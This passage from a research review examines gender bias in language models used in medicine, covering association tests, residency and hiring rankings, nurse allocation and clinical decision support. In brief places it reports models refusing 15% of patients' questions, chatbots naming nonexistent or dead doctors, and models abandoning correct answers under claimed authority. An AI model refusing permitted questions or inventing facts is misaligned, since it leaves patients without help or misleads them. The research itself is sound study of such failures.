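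In the article's results, stronger associations predicted fewer discriminatory choices, the opposite of what the abstract reports. For gender, the odds ratio was 0.055, so each one-point rise in the association score divided the odds of a stereotyped decision by about 18.

The next table shows how large that effect is. The column for Bai and colleagues uses their fitted model. The other two columns assume, for illustration, that a model with a score of 0 makes stereotyped decisions half the time. The last column shows the result if Jia and colleagues had accidentally reversed one variable, which would turn 0.055 into 1 ÷ 0.055, or about 18.

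| Association score | Bai and colleagues (odds ratio 2.68) | Jia and colleagues as reported (0.055) | Jia and colleagues if reversed (18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 37% stereotyped | 95% stereotyped | 5% stereotyped |
| 0 | 61% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 81% | 5% | 95% |

Taken literally, the reported figure means that when the model assigned all the words for power to Jeffery, it nearly always chose Anna as the confident surgeon.

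Jia and colleagues notice the reversal and attribute it to "safety over-correction". In their view, obvious bias triggers the model's safety training, which pushes it toward a fair decision, while subtler bias does not. This is possible if the model's word list was still in its context when it made the decision. The article describes a new session for each trial but leaves unclear whether the two tasks in a pair shared one. If they did not, a high score on the first task could not have affected the second.

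Safety training also explains the results for the other categories poorly. It should have the largest effect on sensitive subjects such as race, but the reversal was weaker for race (odds ratio 0.166) than for healthcare (0.087). The healthcare category compares Western with traditional Chinese medicine and one type of psychotherapy with another, and these preferences seem less likely than racial stereotypes to trigger a strong safety response.

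A coding error would explain the pattern more simply. The article defines 1 as a stereotyped decision and 0 as the reverse. If the analysis used the opposite codes, or if the software estimated the probability of a 0, every odds ratio would be inverted. The labels could have led to such an error, because Bai and colleagues use "a" for the disadvantaged group and the words stereotypically linked to it, while Jia and colleagues use "a" for the privileged group and positive words. Switching between these schemes reverses the result unless both the groups and the words are swapped. Other parts of the article also read as if the relationship were positive, including a passage that says gender stereotypes translate directly into clinical advice.

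Combining different datasets could also produce a negative relationship. Socioeconomic status had a high association score (0.56) but the lowest decision bias of any category, while religion had a low association score (0.18) and the highest decision bias. If the five gender datasets differed in the same way, the combined regression could be negative even if higher scores went with more stereotyped decisions within each dataset. Alternatively, the model might compensate by giving Anna the better role because it had just given Jeffery the better words. GPT-4 did not do this in the experiment by Bai and colleagues, but DeepSeek-Chat might.

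A coding error seems the most likely of these explanations, though the article does not prove it. A table of raw counts showing how often Anna got the confident role after high and after low scores would settle the question. Jia and colleagues put their study materials in a public repository, so other researchers can try to check. Until someone does, the study cannot support either the claim in its abstract or the idea that stereotyped models make fairer decisions.

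The positive result from Bai and colleagues may have arisen because GPT-4 wrote its word list before making the decision and then stayed consistent with it. The decision also used the same or similar ideas as the list, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap may limit how well the test represents real use. Their decision results for power were also unstable. Men got the leading role 72% of the time in a version that used synonyms, but 48% of the time in another version, which is no different from chance.

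### Does a forced choice create the preference?

A person with no opinion about Jeffery and Anna would still have to put a name after "timid", so critics can argue that the test creates the preference it is meant to detect. GPT-4's results on a direct test support this argument. When the model could answer that there was not enough information, it did so for 99.8% of ambiguous questions about gender.

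The order of the words could then make a small preference look like a large one. Once a model has written "weak" next to Anna's name, it may put "timid" and "submissive" there too, just because the words are similar. This would explain GPT-4's all-or-nothing answers. In that case, the placement of all ten words gives little more evidence about gender than the placement of the first.

Jessica (2024), in the statistics blog post *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, raises a broader objection to an early version of the study by Bai and colleagues. Models learn so many associations that later training cannot remove every unwanted one for every possible prompt, so it is unsurprising that researchers can construct a task that reveals some. She suggests asking how likely the task is to occur in real use. The surgical example is unlikely to occur, because no hospital needs to decide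 which surgeon will be submissive.

The main reply is that if the artificial format alone created the preferences, women would get the power words as often as men, and the average would be close to zero. Averages were close to zero in the first wording of two other tests, in which Bai and colleagues had the same eight models assign pleasant and unpleasant words to white or Hispanic names (−0.02) and to white or Asian names (−0.03). The averages for power were 0.26 to 0.38, with several pairs of names and the words in random order.

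Bai and colleagues also described one person at a time and asked GPT-4 to answer yes or no. On a scale from 0 (always no) to 1 (always yes), it scored 1.00 for a man as leader and 0.75 for a woman. For the supporting role, it scored 0.94 for a man and 1.00 for a woman. Some of the link between gender and power therefore remained without a direct choice between two people. In the science version, strangely, GPT-4 scored 0.91 for a woman taking a science class and only 0.18 for a man. In both versions it had just completed the forced-choice word list, so the experiment did not entirely remove that list's influence.

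The models tended to assign powerless words to women, but flattery is an unlikely explanation because most of those words are unflattering. In the stories that Menz and colleagues collected, unflattering words such as "arrogant" and "incompetent" produced mostly men. A simple habit of speaking well of women cannot explain both results, but a link between men and power could explain why "weak" and "timid" were linked to women instead.

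But in the same stories, gender did not differ consistently between assertive clinicians and passive, quiet ones, and the ChatGPT-5.0 letters contained about as many agentic words for women as for men. These studies used different models, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. They suggest that a model can associate men with power when it has to choose, yet show little sign of this in ordinary writing. The forced-choice scores are best treated as a warning that the association exists and might appear in some tasks, but they don't measure how often it will.

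### Action words and men

A related pattern appears in tests that do not ask models to choose between a man and a woman. In *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, Guilbeault and Desikan (2026) took about 103,000 common English words and phrases that people had rated from abstract to concrete, and measured how strongly 12 language models associated each term with men or women. The models ranged from simple word embeddings to recent generative systems.

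More abstract terms were more strongly associated with men in all 12 models. Verbs and adverbs were also more strongly associated with men than nouns were, whatever the subject. Guilbeault and Desikan connect this to the stereotype that men act and take charge. They also examined data from a task in which people and models responded to a word with three associated words. Abstract words prompted more male-associated responses, although the task did not mention gender.

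The correlation between abstractness and male association is real but weak, averaging about 0.17, which accounts for only 3% of the variation between terms. The free-association result also concerns abstract words, only some of which are verbs. In medicine, the categories do not neatly match the stereotype, because "comfort" and "listen" are verbs, while "leader", "chief" and "director" are nouns.

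Researchers might build a word list for diagnosis mostly from verbs, such as "diagnoses", "identifies" and "interprets", but a list for caregiving from words like "caring" and "bedside". The diagnosis list could have a slightly stronger association with men because of its verbs, even if the model had no stereotype about diagnostic skill. Comparing verbs with verbs ("diagnoses" and "comforts") and nouns with nouns ("diagnostician" and "caregiver") would help separate the effect of grammar from that of stereotype.

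## Choosing and assigning doctors and nurses

Word associations would matter more if they changed who gets a training post, a patient or a referral. The decisions that Jia and colleagues collected can't show whether they do, partly because the roles on offer were themselves stereotyped words, such as "confident" and "submissive". Other researchers have given models more realistic choices between clinicians who differ only in gender.

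### Ranking applicants for residency

The largest test on doctors used models that are now old. In *Evaluation of Bias Towards Medical Professionals in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Mistral Large rank invented applicants for residencies in 12 specialties. To test gender, they made a male and a female version of each of five résumés, without names and identical except for the stated gender. They drew 1,000 résumés at random from these ten, with repeats, and asked the models to rank them by hiring priority in groups of five, making each request five times. Together with tests of race and applicants' names, this produced 900,000 résumé evaluations.

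The table shows how often each model ranked a woman first in six of the specialties, alongside women's actual share of each specialty.

| Specialty | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Haiku | Mistral Large | Women in the specialty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurological surgery | 50.4% | 32.1% | 34.3% | 9.6% |
| General surgery | 52.3% | 33.7% | 35.2% | 22.6% |
| Orthopedics | 48.0% | 38.8% | 40.3% | 5.9% |
| Family medicine | 58.7% | 66.3% | 54.7% | 42.3% |
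| Dermatology | 59.5% | 74.6% | 50.0% | 52.2% |
| Obstetrics and gynecology | 69.2% | 92.0% | 70.0% | 60.5% |

A model that ignored gender would have put women first about half the time. Claude and Mistral put a man first almost twice as often as a woman in general surgery, and about one and a half times as often in orthopedics. Claude put women first by two to one in family medicine, almost three to one in dermatology and more than eleven to one in obstetrics and gynecology. GPT-4 had no significant preference for men in any specialty, though the abstract reports a preference for men in surgery and orthopedics without mentioning this exception.

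These percentages are less precise than the figure of 900,000 suggests. Each comes from about 1,000 rankings, produced by ranking 200 sets five times each, and all the sets were drawn from the same ten résumés. If the repeats mostly agreed, the margin of error is roughly seven percentage points either way, rather than three. Claude's and Mistral's preferences in surgery are larger than that margin, but Mistral's slight preference for women in family medicine is not.

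Half of the applicants were women, with the same qualifications as the men, so a model that puts women first a third of the time disadvantages them, even in a specialty where fewer than a quarter of doctors are women. Chen, Xu and colleagues point out that the models chose a higher proportion of women than work in most of these fields, but the proportion of women in a field is the wrong baseline for ranking applicants.

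The workforce figures help explain the pattern. In at least 62 of the 66 possible pairs of the twelve specialties, Claude favored women more in the specialty that has more women in the actual workforce. The other two models matched the workforce on at least 58 pairs each. GPT-4 and Claude also favored women overall, ranking them first 55% and 58% of the time on average. The stories about named workers in *More Women, Same Stereotypes* also combined more women with a traditional ordering of jobs by gender.

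### Newer hiring tests

Nobody appears to have repeated the residency test on newer models, but researchers have run broader hiring tests. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, pairs of CVs for 70 occupations. He presented each pair twice, swapping the man's and the woman's names between the CVs. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time. Every model favored women overall. With the models' results combined, women were also chosen more often in every occupation, although the difference for carpenters was not significant. The preference tended to be stronger in occupations with more women (r = 0.48).

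Rozado also had the models score each CV separately from 1 to 10. Women scored higher by a negligible 0.09 standard deviations. A hospital that asks a model to rate applicants one at a time may therefore see less gender bias than one that asks it to choose among them.

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reviews similar studies, including JobFair, which used real, anonymized résumés and covered healthcare among other industries. Seven of the ten models it tested were biased against men in at least one industry. Together with Rozado's results, this makes a general preference for male candidates unlikely in models of that period, but they could still have preferred men in a field such as orthopedics.

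### The order of the candidates

The order of the CVs affected the models' choices more than gender did in Rozado's test. The models chose the first CV 63.5% of the time, and 21 of the 22 chose it significantly more often than chance.

In *Fragile preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2026) found larger effects with résumés for four occupations, including registered nurse. The three models in this test tended to choose the first résumé when both were strong and the second when both were weak. Given a man and a woman, GPT-4o-mini chose the candidate in the favored position 92.8% of the time and the woman 54.8% of the time. Nearly all the candidates it chose from the other position were women. Order would probably matter less among ordinary applicants, because Yin and colleagues deliberately used résumés of similar quality whose ranking changed with the order.

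Even a model that chose candidates only by their position in a list could disadvantage women if the order were related to gender. Men hold most senior posts in academic medicine, so a list sorted by rank would tend to put them near the top. Shuffling the list would remove that disadvantage, but the choice would still be arbitrary. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, designed prompts in which a particular candidate should have a 50% chance of being chosen, including for nursing jobs. In many cases, GPT-4 chose that candidate almost always or almost never, depending on the order.

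### Assigning nurses to home visits

The most recent test of this kind, *Decision-Architecture Dependence and Patient-Gender-Conditioned Allocation in Large-Language-Model-Assisted Nursing Allocation* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), simulates a Chinese service that sends registered nurses to patients' homes. On August 14, 2026, Li and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with step-by-step reasoning turned off. Each prompt described a task and two nurses, a man and a woman, with the same degree, eight years of experience, the necessary training and similar workloads. The model had to score each nurse from 0 to 100 and then choose one, even if it rated them equally.

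The prompts covered eight technical tasks (such as drawing blood), eight relational tasks (such as nutrition advice) and eight intimate tasks (such as replacing a urinary catheter). Each prompt had two versions, one with the man as Candidate A and one with the woman. Six of the intimate tasks also had separate versions for male and female patients. This made 60 prompts, and three runs on each of the three models gave 540 outputs.

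Li and colleagues expected the models to choose men more often for technical tasks than for relational ones, but the models chose men in 72 of 144 outputs (50%) for each. The split was even because the models chose Candidate A in all 288 technical and relational outputs, and the experiment made the man Candidate A in half of them, so it isn't evidence of fairness. In 285 outputs, the model had just given both nurses the same score. In the other three, Candidate A scored slightly higher.

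Neither the choices nor the scores favored men for technical work, so the results don't support the expected pattern. But they don't rule out a gender preference in the models, because a strong tendency to choose Candidate A could hide one.

The order in which candidates are listed can hide a gender preference, as an example adapted from Yin and colleagues shows. Suppose a model scores a female nurse at 5.1 and a male nurse at 5.0, then adds 0.2 to whichever is listed first. The first nurse always wins, so if each is listed first equally often, the choices split evenly even though the model slightly prefers the woman. To reveal the preference, Yin and colleagues recommend repeating the question at a higher temperature, which makes the model's answers more random. If the randomness moves the first nurse's score by up to 0.4 in either direction, the woman wins 87.5% of the time when she is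 first, but the man wins only 62.5% of the time when he is first.

Li and colleagues had already set the temperature to 1, the level Yin and colleagues used for this purpose, and still got Candidate A every time. In the example, a bonus of 0.6 for being listed first would also produce Candidate A every time, so the preference for the woman would stay hidden.

The tied scores are better evidence that the models treated the nurses as equal, but about half of the technical outputs gave both nurses the maximum of 100, which left no room for a small difference to appear. The ties in relational tasks are more informative, because only 17% of those outputs gave both nurses 100. Each model made the same choice in all three runs of every technical and relational prompt, so the 288 choices amount to only 96 different cases.

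It is unclear why the models always chose Candidate A. That nurse came first, had the label "A" and was the first one the model had to evaluate. The sample answer in the prompt also gave "A" as the choice. The label alone probably doesn't explain the result, since the models Rozado tested chose "Candidate A" only 52.3% of the time when he replaced the names with neutral labels. Given two identical nurses and no way to answer "either", a model may have copied the sample answer.

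*Utility Engineering* (2025) argues that a model may express indifference by always picking the option in the same position. This fits the tied scores, but not every order effect. When Yin and colleagues tested choices between paint colors, repeated questions revealed a real preference in eight of 12 cases. Allowing the models to declare a tie did not remove the order effects. Li and colleagues suggest that software should be able to report two nurses as equal and then decide by workload, availability or distance from the patient.

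### Intimate care and the patient's gender

The patient's gender affected the choice of nurse for intimate care. In 57 of 108 matched pairs that differed only in the patient's gender, the models chose the female nurse for the woman and the male nurse for the man. They never did the reverse. They chose the female nurse for both patients in 48 pairs and the male nurse for both in three. Repeated runs cannot explain this one-sided result, because dividing the 57 pairs by three to allow for them still leaves 19 in one direction and none in the other.

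The next table shows how often the models chose the male nurse.

| Patient | Male nurse was Candidate A | Male nurse was Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 3 of 54 | 0 of 54 |
| Man | 49 of 54 | 11 of 54 |

The models strongly favored female nurses for female patients but only weakly favored male nurses for male patients. For female patients, they passed over a man listed first in 51 of 54 cases. For male patients, they usually chose Candidate A, and passed over a woman listed first in only 11 of 54 cases. Of the 57 switches, 46 occurred when the male nurse was Candidate A.

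In the two tasks for women who had recently given birth, breastfeeding guidance and wound care, the models chose the female nurse in all 36 outputs. They also scored her about six points higher on average, so they cannot have been choosing her just to break ties.

Men made up 56% of the nurses chosen for male patients. If the models had simply associated intimate care with women, they should have favored female nurses for every patient, so this result partly contradicts that explanation. The choices fit better with a prediction of what patients would prefer. Li and colleagues cite research on privacy, bodily exposure and discomfort when a man gives intimate care to a woman, and the models may have learned that women object to intimate care from the opposite sex more often than men do. But no patient in the experiment had stated a preference, and a prediction based on gender alone will be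 wrong for a woman who doesn't mind a male nurse and for a man who would be embarrassed by a female one.

Sending a woman to a female patient could still be a reasonable default if most patients would ask for it and anyone could easily change it. But it disadvantages male nurses, who received 63 of the 216 assignments in these six tasks (29%), although half of the patients were men. The default is harder to defend if it keeps men from gaining experience or income.

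Knowing what each patient wants would be most useful. For patients who have not said, a survey of the local population could show how many object to a nurse of the other gender. Adding a sentence saying that the patient has no preference could also help explain the models' behavior. If a model's choices were based on assumptions about patients' wishes, it should then treat the nurses equally. If it still chose the woman, it would be following a stereotype or a fixed rule. Li and colleagues also propose varying the patient's gender in the other tasks. If the models chose female nurses for female patients even for nutrition advice, bodily privacy could not be the reason.

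### From words to choices

A forced-choice association test gives a model little besides names and words, so even a weak association can decide the answer. A choice between people usually also includes qualifications, a job description and the order in which candidates are listed, and any of these can outweigh the association. As a result, little of a gender skew in one task can carry over to another. GPT-4, for example, wrote 80% of its surgeons as women in the stories that Menz and colleagues collected, but ranked women first for general surgery only 52% of the time.

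Models' choices can also differ by gender when the text contains no gendered description. The nurses' profiles did not mention empathy, physical strength or personality, yet the models chose women for every task after childbirth. Counting communal and agentic words in those prompts would not have revealed this pattern.

The wording of job advertisements could still influence choices indirectly. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* describes a study by Sivakaminathan and Musi in which advertisements for jobs in male-dominated fields emphasized leadership and technical expertise, and ChatGPT repeated this emphasis when it evaluated candidates. An advertisement for a surgical post could have the same effect. Letters of recommendation could also influence choices, though Mao and colleagues found only small differences in the letters they generated, and nobody used those letters to rank applicants.

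To test directly whether a model's descriptions of nurses predict its assignments, researchers could count the words each model uses for female and male nurses and have the same model assign equally qualified nurses to patients. They could then check whether the models with the largest gap in words also have the largest gap in assignments.

### Recommending doctors to patients

Patients can also ask a chatbot to find them a doctor, and the model then names people instead of choosing from a list. Researchers tested such requests twice in April 2023. Oca, Meller and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Inaccuracy in AI Chatbot Ophthalmologist Recommendations*, asked three chatbots for four good ophthalmologists in each of the 20 largest American cities. Later that month, Parikh, Oca and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy and Bias in Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Recommendations for Oculoplastic Surgeons*,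 asked the same chatbots for surgeons who operate on the eyelids and the area around the eye. The table shows the percentage of women among the doctors they counted.

| | Ophthalmologists | Oculoplastic surgeons |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 29.5% (13 of 44) | 15.7% (20 of 127) |
| Bing Chat | 1.6% (1 of 62) | 29.7% (27 of 91) |
| Google Bard | 8.0% (4 of 50) | 33.2% (82 of 247) |
| Comparison group | 27.2% of US ophthalmologists | 25.8% of the specialty society's US members |

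ChatGPT recommended the highest share of women in one study and the lowest in the other, so neither result shows a stable gender preference. Bing recommended only one woman among 62 ophthalmologists, too few to be explained by chance if the national share is the right baseline. Oca and colleagues found that the chatbots favored doctors at universities, especially full professors, but 24% of full professors in ophthalmology were women, so this preference cannot explain Bing's result either.

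The figures for oculoplastic surgeons are less precise than they look, because Parikh and colleagues made three different requests per city and counted a surgeon again each time a chatbot repeated the name. Both studies also found that chatbots suggested the wrong people, which is a more immediate problem for patients. Of the 80 people ChatGPT suggested as ophthalmologists, 36 were not ophthalmologists, and some of those were dead or did not exist.

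*Fairness in AI-Driven Oncology* later tested the oncologist recommendations of newer chatbots, including Gemini 1.5 Flash and a GPT-4 version of ChatGPT. But when a chatbot supplies the names itself, a gender gap may reflect which doctors appear most often online rather than a preference for men or women. To separate these explanations, researchers could give a current model a fixed list of local doctors with similar qualifications and reviews, swap the gender of their names and shuffle the order. They should also vary the patient's gender and the reason for the visit, since a preference for women in gynecology could cancel out a preference for men in surgery.

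## Where a clinician's gender enters clinical decision support

Clinical decision-support software advises clinicians or patients on diagnosis, treatment, urgency or referral. Most of its output is about the patient, whereas hiring, staffing and referral are decisions about clinicians. The clinician's gender should not change the software's advice, because the patient's illness is the same whether Anna Keller or Thomas Keller signed the notes.

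### What a tool receives and returns

A tool built on a language model receives text in several parts. The developer writes a standing instruction that describes the task and often gives the model a role. The patient's details follow, sometimes with notes and opinions from other clinicians, and then the user's question.

Models used for clinical decision support often give their output in a fixed form. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, told three models to act as a clinical decision-support system. For each case, the models returned a diagnosis, a confidence from 0 to 100, a recommended action and an escalation level from 0 (take no action) to 4 (halt and escalate). Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, used a form closer to a symptom checker, in which the model chose between the emergency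 room, a doctor's appointment and self-care.

Advising a patient to book an appointment instead of going to the emergency room could do harm, whereas a warmer explanation might not. Details with no medical meaning can affect a model's advice. Zewe, in *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, describes an MIT study in which typos, extra white space and informal language in patients' messages made treatment recommendations less accurate.

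A clinician's gender can reach the model, or appear in its output, in at least five ways:

| Where the gender appears | What a link between men and diagnosis, or women and care, could change | Tests of the clinician's gender |
|---|---|---|
| A signed note or opinion in the record | A man's diagnosis could count for more than a woman's | One model |
| A question from a named nurse or doctor | A woman could get simpler advice, or be told to ask a doctor | Apparently none |
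| A reply drafted in a clinician's name | Women's drafts could be warmer, and men's more definite about the diagnosis | Apparently none |
| A role given to the model, such as "female doctor" | A "male" model could diagnose better, or a "female" one show more concern | Six models, on diagnosis only |
| An invented case used in teaching | Men could make the diagnoses while women comfort the patients | Short stories only |

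Tools that assign staff or refer patients also choose between clinicians. In *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, Gillani and Baig (2026) had seven models choose among five invented doctors and found that a female name raised a family doctor's chance of being recommended by 2.5 percentage points.

### Opinions from women and men doctors

Zhu and colleagues ran what appears to be the only test of whether a model gives a woman doctor's opinion less weight. They used 308 questions about clinical cases, each with five possible answers. The prompt included a physician's answer, and the researchers changed the physician's stated gender while keeping the case and answer the same. They measured how often GPT-4o switched to the physician's answer when it differed from its own.

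GPT-4o switched its answer after seeing a physician's opinion in 7.6% of cases when the physician was female, 7.5% when the physician was non-binary and 5.0% when the physician was male. If the model associated diagnosis with men, we would expect it to switch more often for male physicians than for female ones. Compared with GPT-4o's accuracy when it saw no opinion, correct answers from women raised accuracy by 3.6 points and correct answers from men raised it by 1.3, while wrong answers lowered it by 4.0 points for women and 2.1 for men.

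Zhu and colleagues give no margin of error for the gender gap. If the physician proposed each of the four answers that GPT-4o had not chosen, each rate comes from about 1,230 trials, and the 2.6-point gap is about 2.7 standard errors. This estimate is rough because trials on the same question are not independent. They also tested five other personal details, including age and religion, which makes a chance finding more likely.

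The words "female" and "non-binary" may themselves have made physicians more persuasive, perhaps because later training discourages models from discounting these groups. In a separate experiment, physicians with no stated gender or track record persuaded GPT-4o 5.4% of the time, close to the figure for men. A real note is more likely to reveal gender through a first name, which might not have the same effect. The researchers did not run the gender test on the two newer models in their study, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.7-plus.

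### Doctors, nurses and professional rank

Rank made a larger difference than gender. The table shows how often each model adopted an answer that differed from its own, depending on who gave it. An attending is a fully qualified doctor responsible for patients.

| Model | Medical student | Resident | Attending | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.0% | 3.2% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3.7-plus | 3.1% | 4.4% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
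| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 5.4% | 7.4% | 14.4% |

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, found a similar pattern in 11 smaller models. On one set of medical examination questions, a version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54% correctly without help. Its accuracy fell to 52% when the prompt attributed a wrong answer to a first-year medical student, and to 19% when the prompt attributed the wrong answer to a board-certified physician.

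Trusting a specialist more than a student is generally reasonable because specialists are more often right, but the risk is that the model follows the job title when the evidence in the case points elsewhere. A valid explanation can outweigh rank. GPT-4o corrected 58.0% of its errors when a medical student gave the right answer with a valid explanation, compared with 36.4% when a specialist gave the right answer without one. Rank also lost its advantage when Zhu and colleagues repeated the same objection over ten turns. GPT-4o abandoned a correct answer at some point in 22.7% of conversations after plain disagreement, but in fewer than 10% when the objector claimed to be a physician or senior physician.

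Neither study included a nurse, so the evidence on nurses is thinner. Lee (2026), in *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict*, asked six models to rank people in ten occupations by their suitability for a volunteer job reviewing incoming reports for reliability. Each model's average ranking placed the surgeon immediately above the nurse. But the middle positions varied considerably between runs, and the task differs from weighing clinicians' opinions about a patient.

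*Why LLMs Give In* (2026) uses a more direct comparison, in which a nurse practitioner or a physician makes the same false medical claim. The nurse practitioner says "I've found that", while the physician says the more forceful "I can tell you that", so a difference between the two could come from the wording as well as the rank. Nurse practitioners also have advanced training and can diagnose patients, so the result may not apply to other nurses.

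None of these comparisons of rank includes the clinician's gender. But a model that gives nurses less weight would affect women more, even if it ignored gender. Suppose a hospital has 100 doctors and 300 nurses, and women make up 42% of the doctors and 87% of the nurses, as in the American workforce. A tool accepts 12% of corrections from doctors and 4% from nurses, whatever their gender. If everyone offers the same number of corrections, the tool accepts 5.1% of those from women and 8.8% of those from men. The gap comes entirely from occupation, so it disappears when women and men in the same occupation are compared.

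To separate the effect of rank from that of gender, researchers would need four versions of each note, signed by a woman doctor, a man doctor, a woman nurse and a man nurse. Comparing doctors with nurses of the same gender would measure the effect of rank, and comparing women with men in the same job would measure the effect of gender. A larger gender gap among doctors than among nurses would suggest that the two interact. Nobody appears to have run this experiment. Labeling the signer only as a "nurse" would not separate rank from gender, because the models that Menz and colleagues tested made nearly all nurses women by default.

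### Questions and replies with a clinician's name

Models answer clinicians differently from patients. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) tested 41 models on requests for mental health advice, with the same cases written as if by a clinician, a caregiver or a patient. The models recommended consulting a professional in 95% of answers to patients and caregivers, but in only 66% of answers to clinicians and 58% of answers to clinicians on medication questions.

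*Who's Asking?* (2025) found that when a question included the patient's circumstances, answers contained on average 15% less medical knowledge and 15% more emotional support. Models refused 15% of patients' questions and 5% of practitioners'.

These results concern the user's role, but gender could matter if a model uses it to infer that role. Suppose Anna Keller and Thomas each ask about a drug dose without giving their jobs. If the model treats Thomas as a doctor but Anna as a nurse or a patient's relative, it may give her more reassurance and less detail. This is plausible because the older models in the pronoun tests often used gender to identify the doctor in ambiguous sentences. A clear job title should reduce the need for this inference. Researchers could test this by sending the same question under both names, with and without "Dr.", and comparing the doses, warnings and referrals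 in the answers.

A drafted reply combines a patient's message with a clinician's name. Hospitals have connected such drafting tools to their record systems. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* gives an example about a patient's knee and elbow pain, in which the draft discusses a possible X-ray or physical therapy and ends with a staff member's name. If the model linked women with care, the draft might open with more sympathy when the clinician is named Anna and go straight to the X-ray when the clinician is named Thomas.

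A difference in warmth would matter less if the advice stayed the same, and some doctors might want it. It would be more serious if drafts for female doctors were less definite about what the patient should do. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. Several found that the drafts showed more empathy than doctors' own messages, and clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts before sending them. Editing could remove a gender difference or add one, so a test should compare both the drafts and the messages that clinicians send.

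Patients' wording complicates such a test. *Patient Use of Physicians' First (Given) Name in Direct Patient Electronic Messaging* examined 29,498 messages that included the doctor's name. The odds that patients used a first name were 2.15 times as high for women doctors as for men, after adjusting for factors such as age, specialty and training level. A message that begins "Hi Anna" gives the model less evidence of rank than one that begins "Dear Dr. Keller". If drafts for women sounded less authoritative, the missing title could be the reason, even if the model treated "Dr. Anna Keller" and "Dr. Thomas Keller" identically.

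### Models with a female or male role

In *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare*, Liu, Ke and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's diagnoses change when the prompt gives the model itself a gender. They told six models to act as female, as male or with no stated gender, and gave them 117 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine's Image Challenge, a quiz for doctors. Each case included a short description of the patient, five possible diagnoses and, in place of the image, a written interpretation that experts had confirmed.

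Each model answered two prompts per case. Both asked for a diagnosis, but one then asked whether the patient's gender was relevant to the diagnosis, and the other whether it was necessary. The researchers ran each prompt three times for each role. The table shows the share of cases in which the result was the same for all three roles.

| Model | Diagnosis | Is the patient's gender relevant? | Is the patient's gender necessary? |
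|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 97.4% | Over 90% | Over 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Over 90% | 81.2% | Over 95% |
| o3-mini | Over 90% | 90% or less | Over 95% |
| Phi-4-mini | 91.5% | 90% or less | Over 95% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Over 95% | 90% or less | 90.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Over 90% | 59.0% | 78.6% |

The models' diagnostic results rarely changed with their assigned gender, so a "male" model could not be much more accurate than a "female" one. GPT-4.1's result changed in only three of the 117 cases, so its accuracy as a man and as a woman can differ by at most 2.6 percentage points. Phi-4-mini, the least consistent model, changed in ten cases, which limits the difference to 8.5 points. But the measure only records whether a diagnosis was right or wrong, so two different wrong diagnoses count as consistent. This hardly affects GPT-4.1, which was right 94% of the time, but Gemma was right only 48%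 of the time and may have changed its diagnosis more often than the table shows.

The cases may also have been too easy to reveal a difference. Liu, Ke and colleagues included only cases whose images an earlier model had interpreted correctly, which removed every case in the "hard" category. A gender effect might be larger when the diagnosis is uncertain.

Llama classified the patient's gender as relevant, and as necessary, more often in the male role than in the female role. These differences were significant for both easy and medium cases (p < 0.001). GPT-4.1's answers differed significantly between roles only on relevance in easy cases (p < 0.05). The abstract's claim that all the models showed substantial inconsistency is therefore too strong for GPT-4.1, and for most of the models' answers on necessity.

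The results for individual specialties come from very few cases. In cardiology, Llama labeled the patient's gender necessary in 0% of cases when answering as a woman and 15.4% when answering as a man, which fits zero and two cases out of 13. In neurology, it labeled gender relevant in 0% of cases when answering as a woman, 33.3% as a man and 50% with no stated gender, which fits zero, two and three cases out of six.

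Some of the answers also contradict each other. A fact that is necessary for a diagnosis must also be relevant to it, but when GPT-4.1 was not assigned a gender, it labeled the patient's gender relevant in 20% of infectious disease cases and necessary in 40%. The models may have interpreted the two questions inconsistently, regardless of the role they were given.

Chance could explain much of the inconsistency in the better models. Even if gender has no effect, a model that gives its usual answer 93% of the time and the opposite answer otherwise will give the same answer three times in a row only about 80% of the time. That is close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 81.2%. Liu, Ke and colleagues repeated the prompts to examine this kind of variation but did not report how often repeated answers agreed within the same role. Llama's significant differences are harder to attribute to chance.

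It is also unclear whether these judgments would affect a patient. Liu, Ke and colleagues imagine a woman with chest pain who gets a full heart examination from a "female" model, while a "male" model attributes her symptoms to stress. They did not observe this, and Llama in fact attached more importance to the patient's gender in the male role. They also did not assess which judgments were medically correct. The experiment shows that a gendered role can change a model's output about a case, but it did not measure care or empathy and found little effect on diagnosis.

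Assigning a model a clinical occupation can also change its accuracy. In *The Persona Paradox* (2026), Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues told five medical models to act as an emergency physician or an emergency nurse. Both roles raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points in emergency cases and lowered it by about 10 points in primary care. This could happen if either role made the models recommend emergency care more often. In contrast, *Dissecting Role Cognition in Medical LLMs via Neuronal Ablation* (2025) tested seven doctor roles, from medical student to expert, and found no significant improvement in accuracy on medical questions. Neither study varied gender, so a difference between "doctor" and "nurse" roles in such tests would not be evidence of a gender effect.

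### Invented cases for teaching

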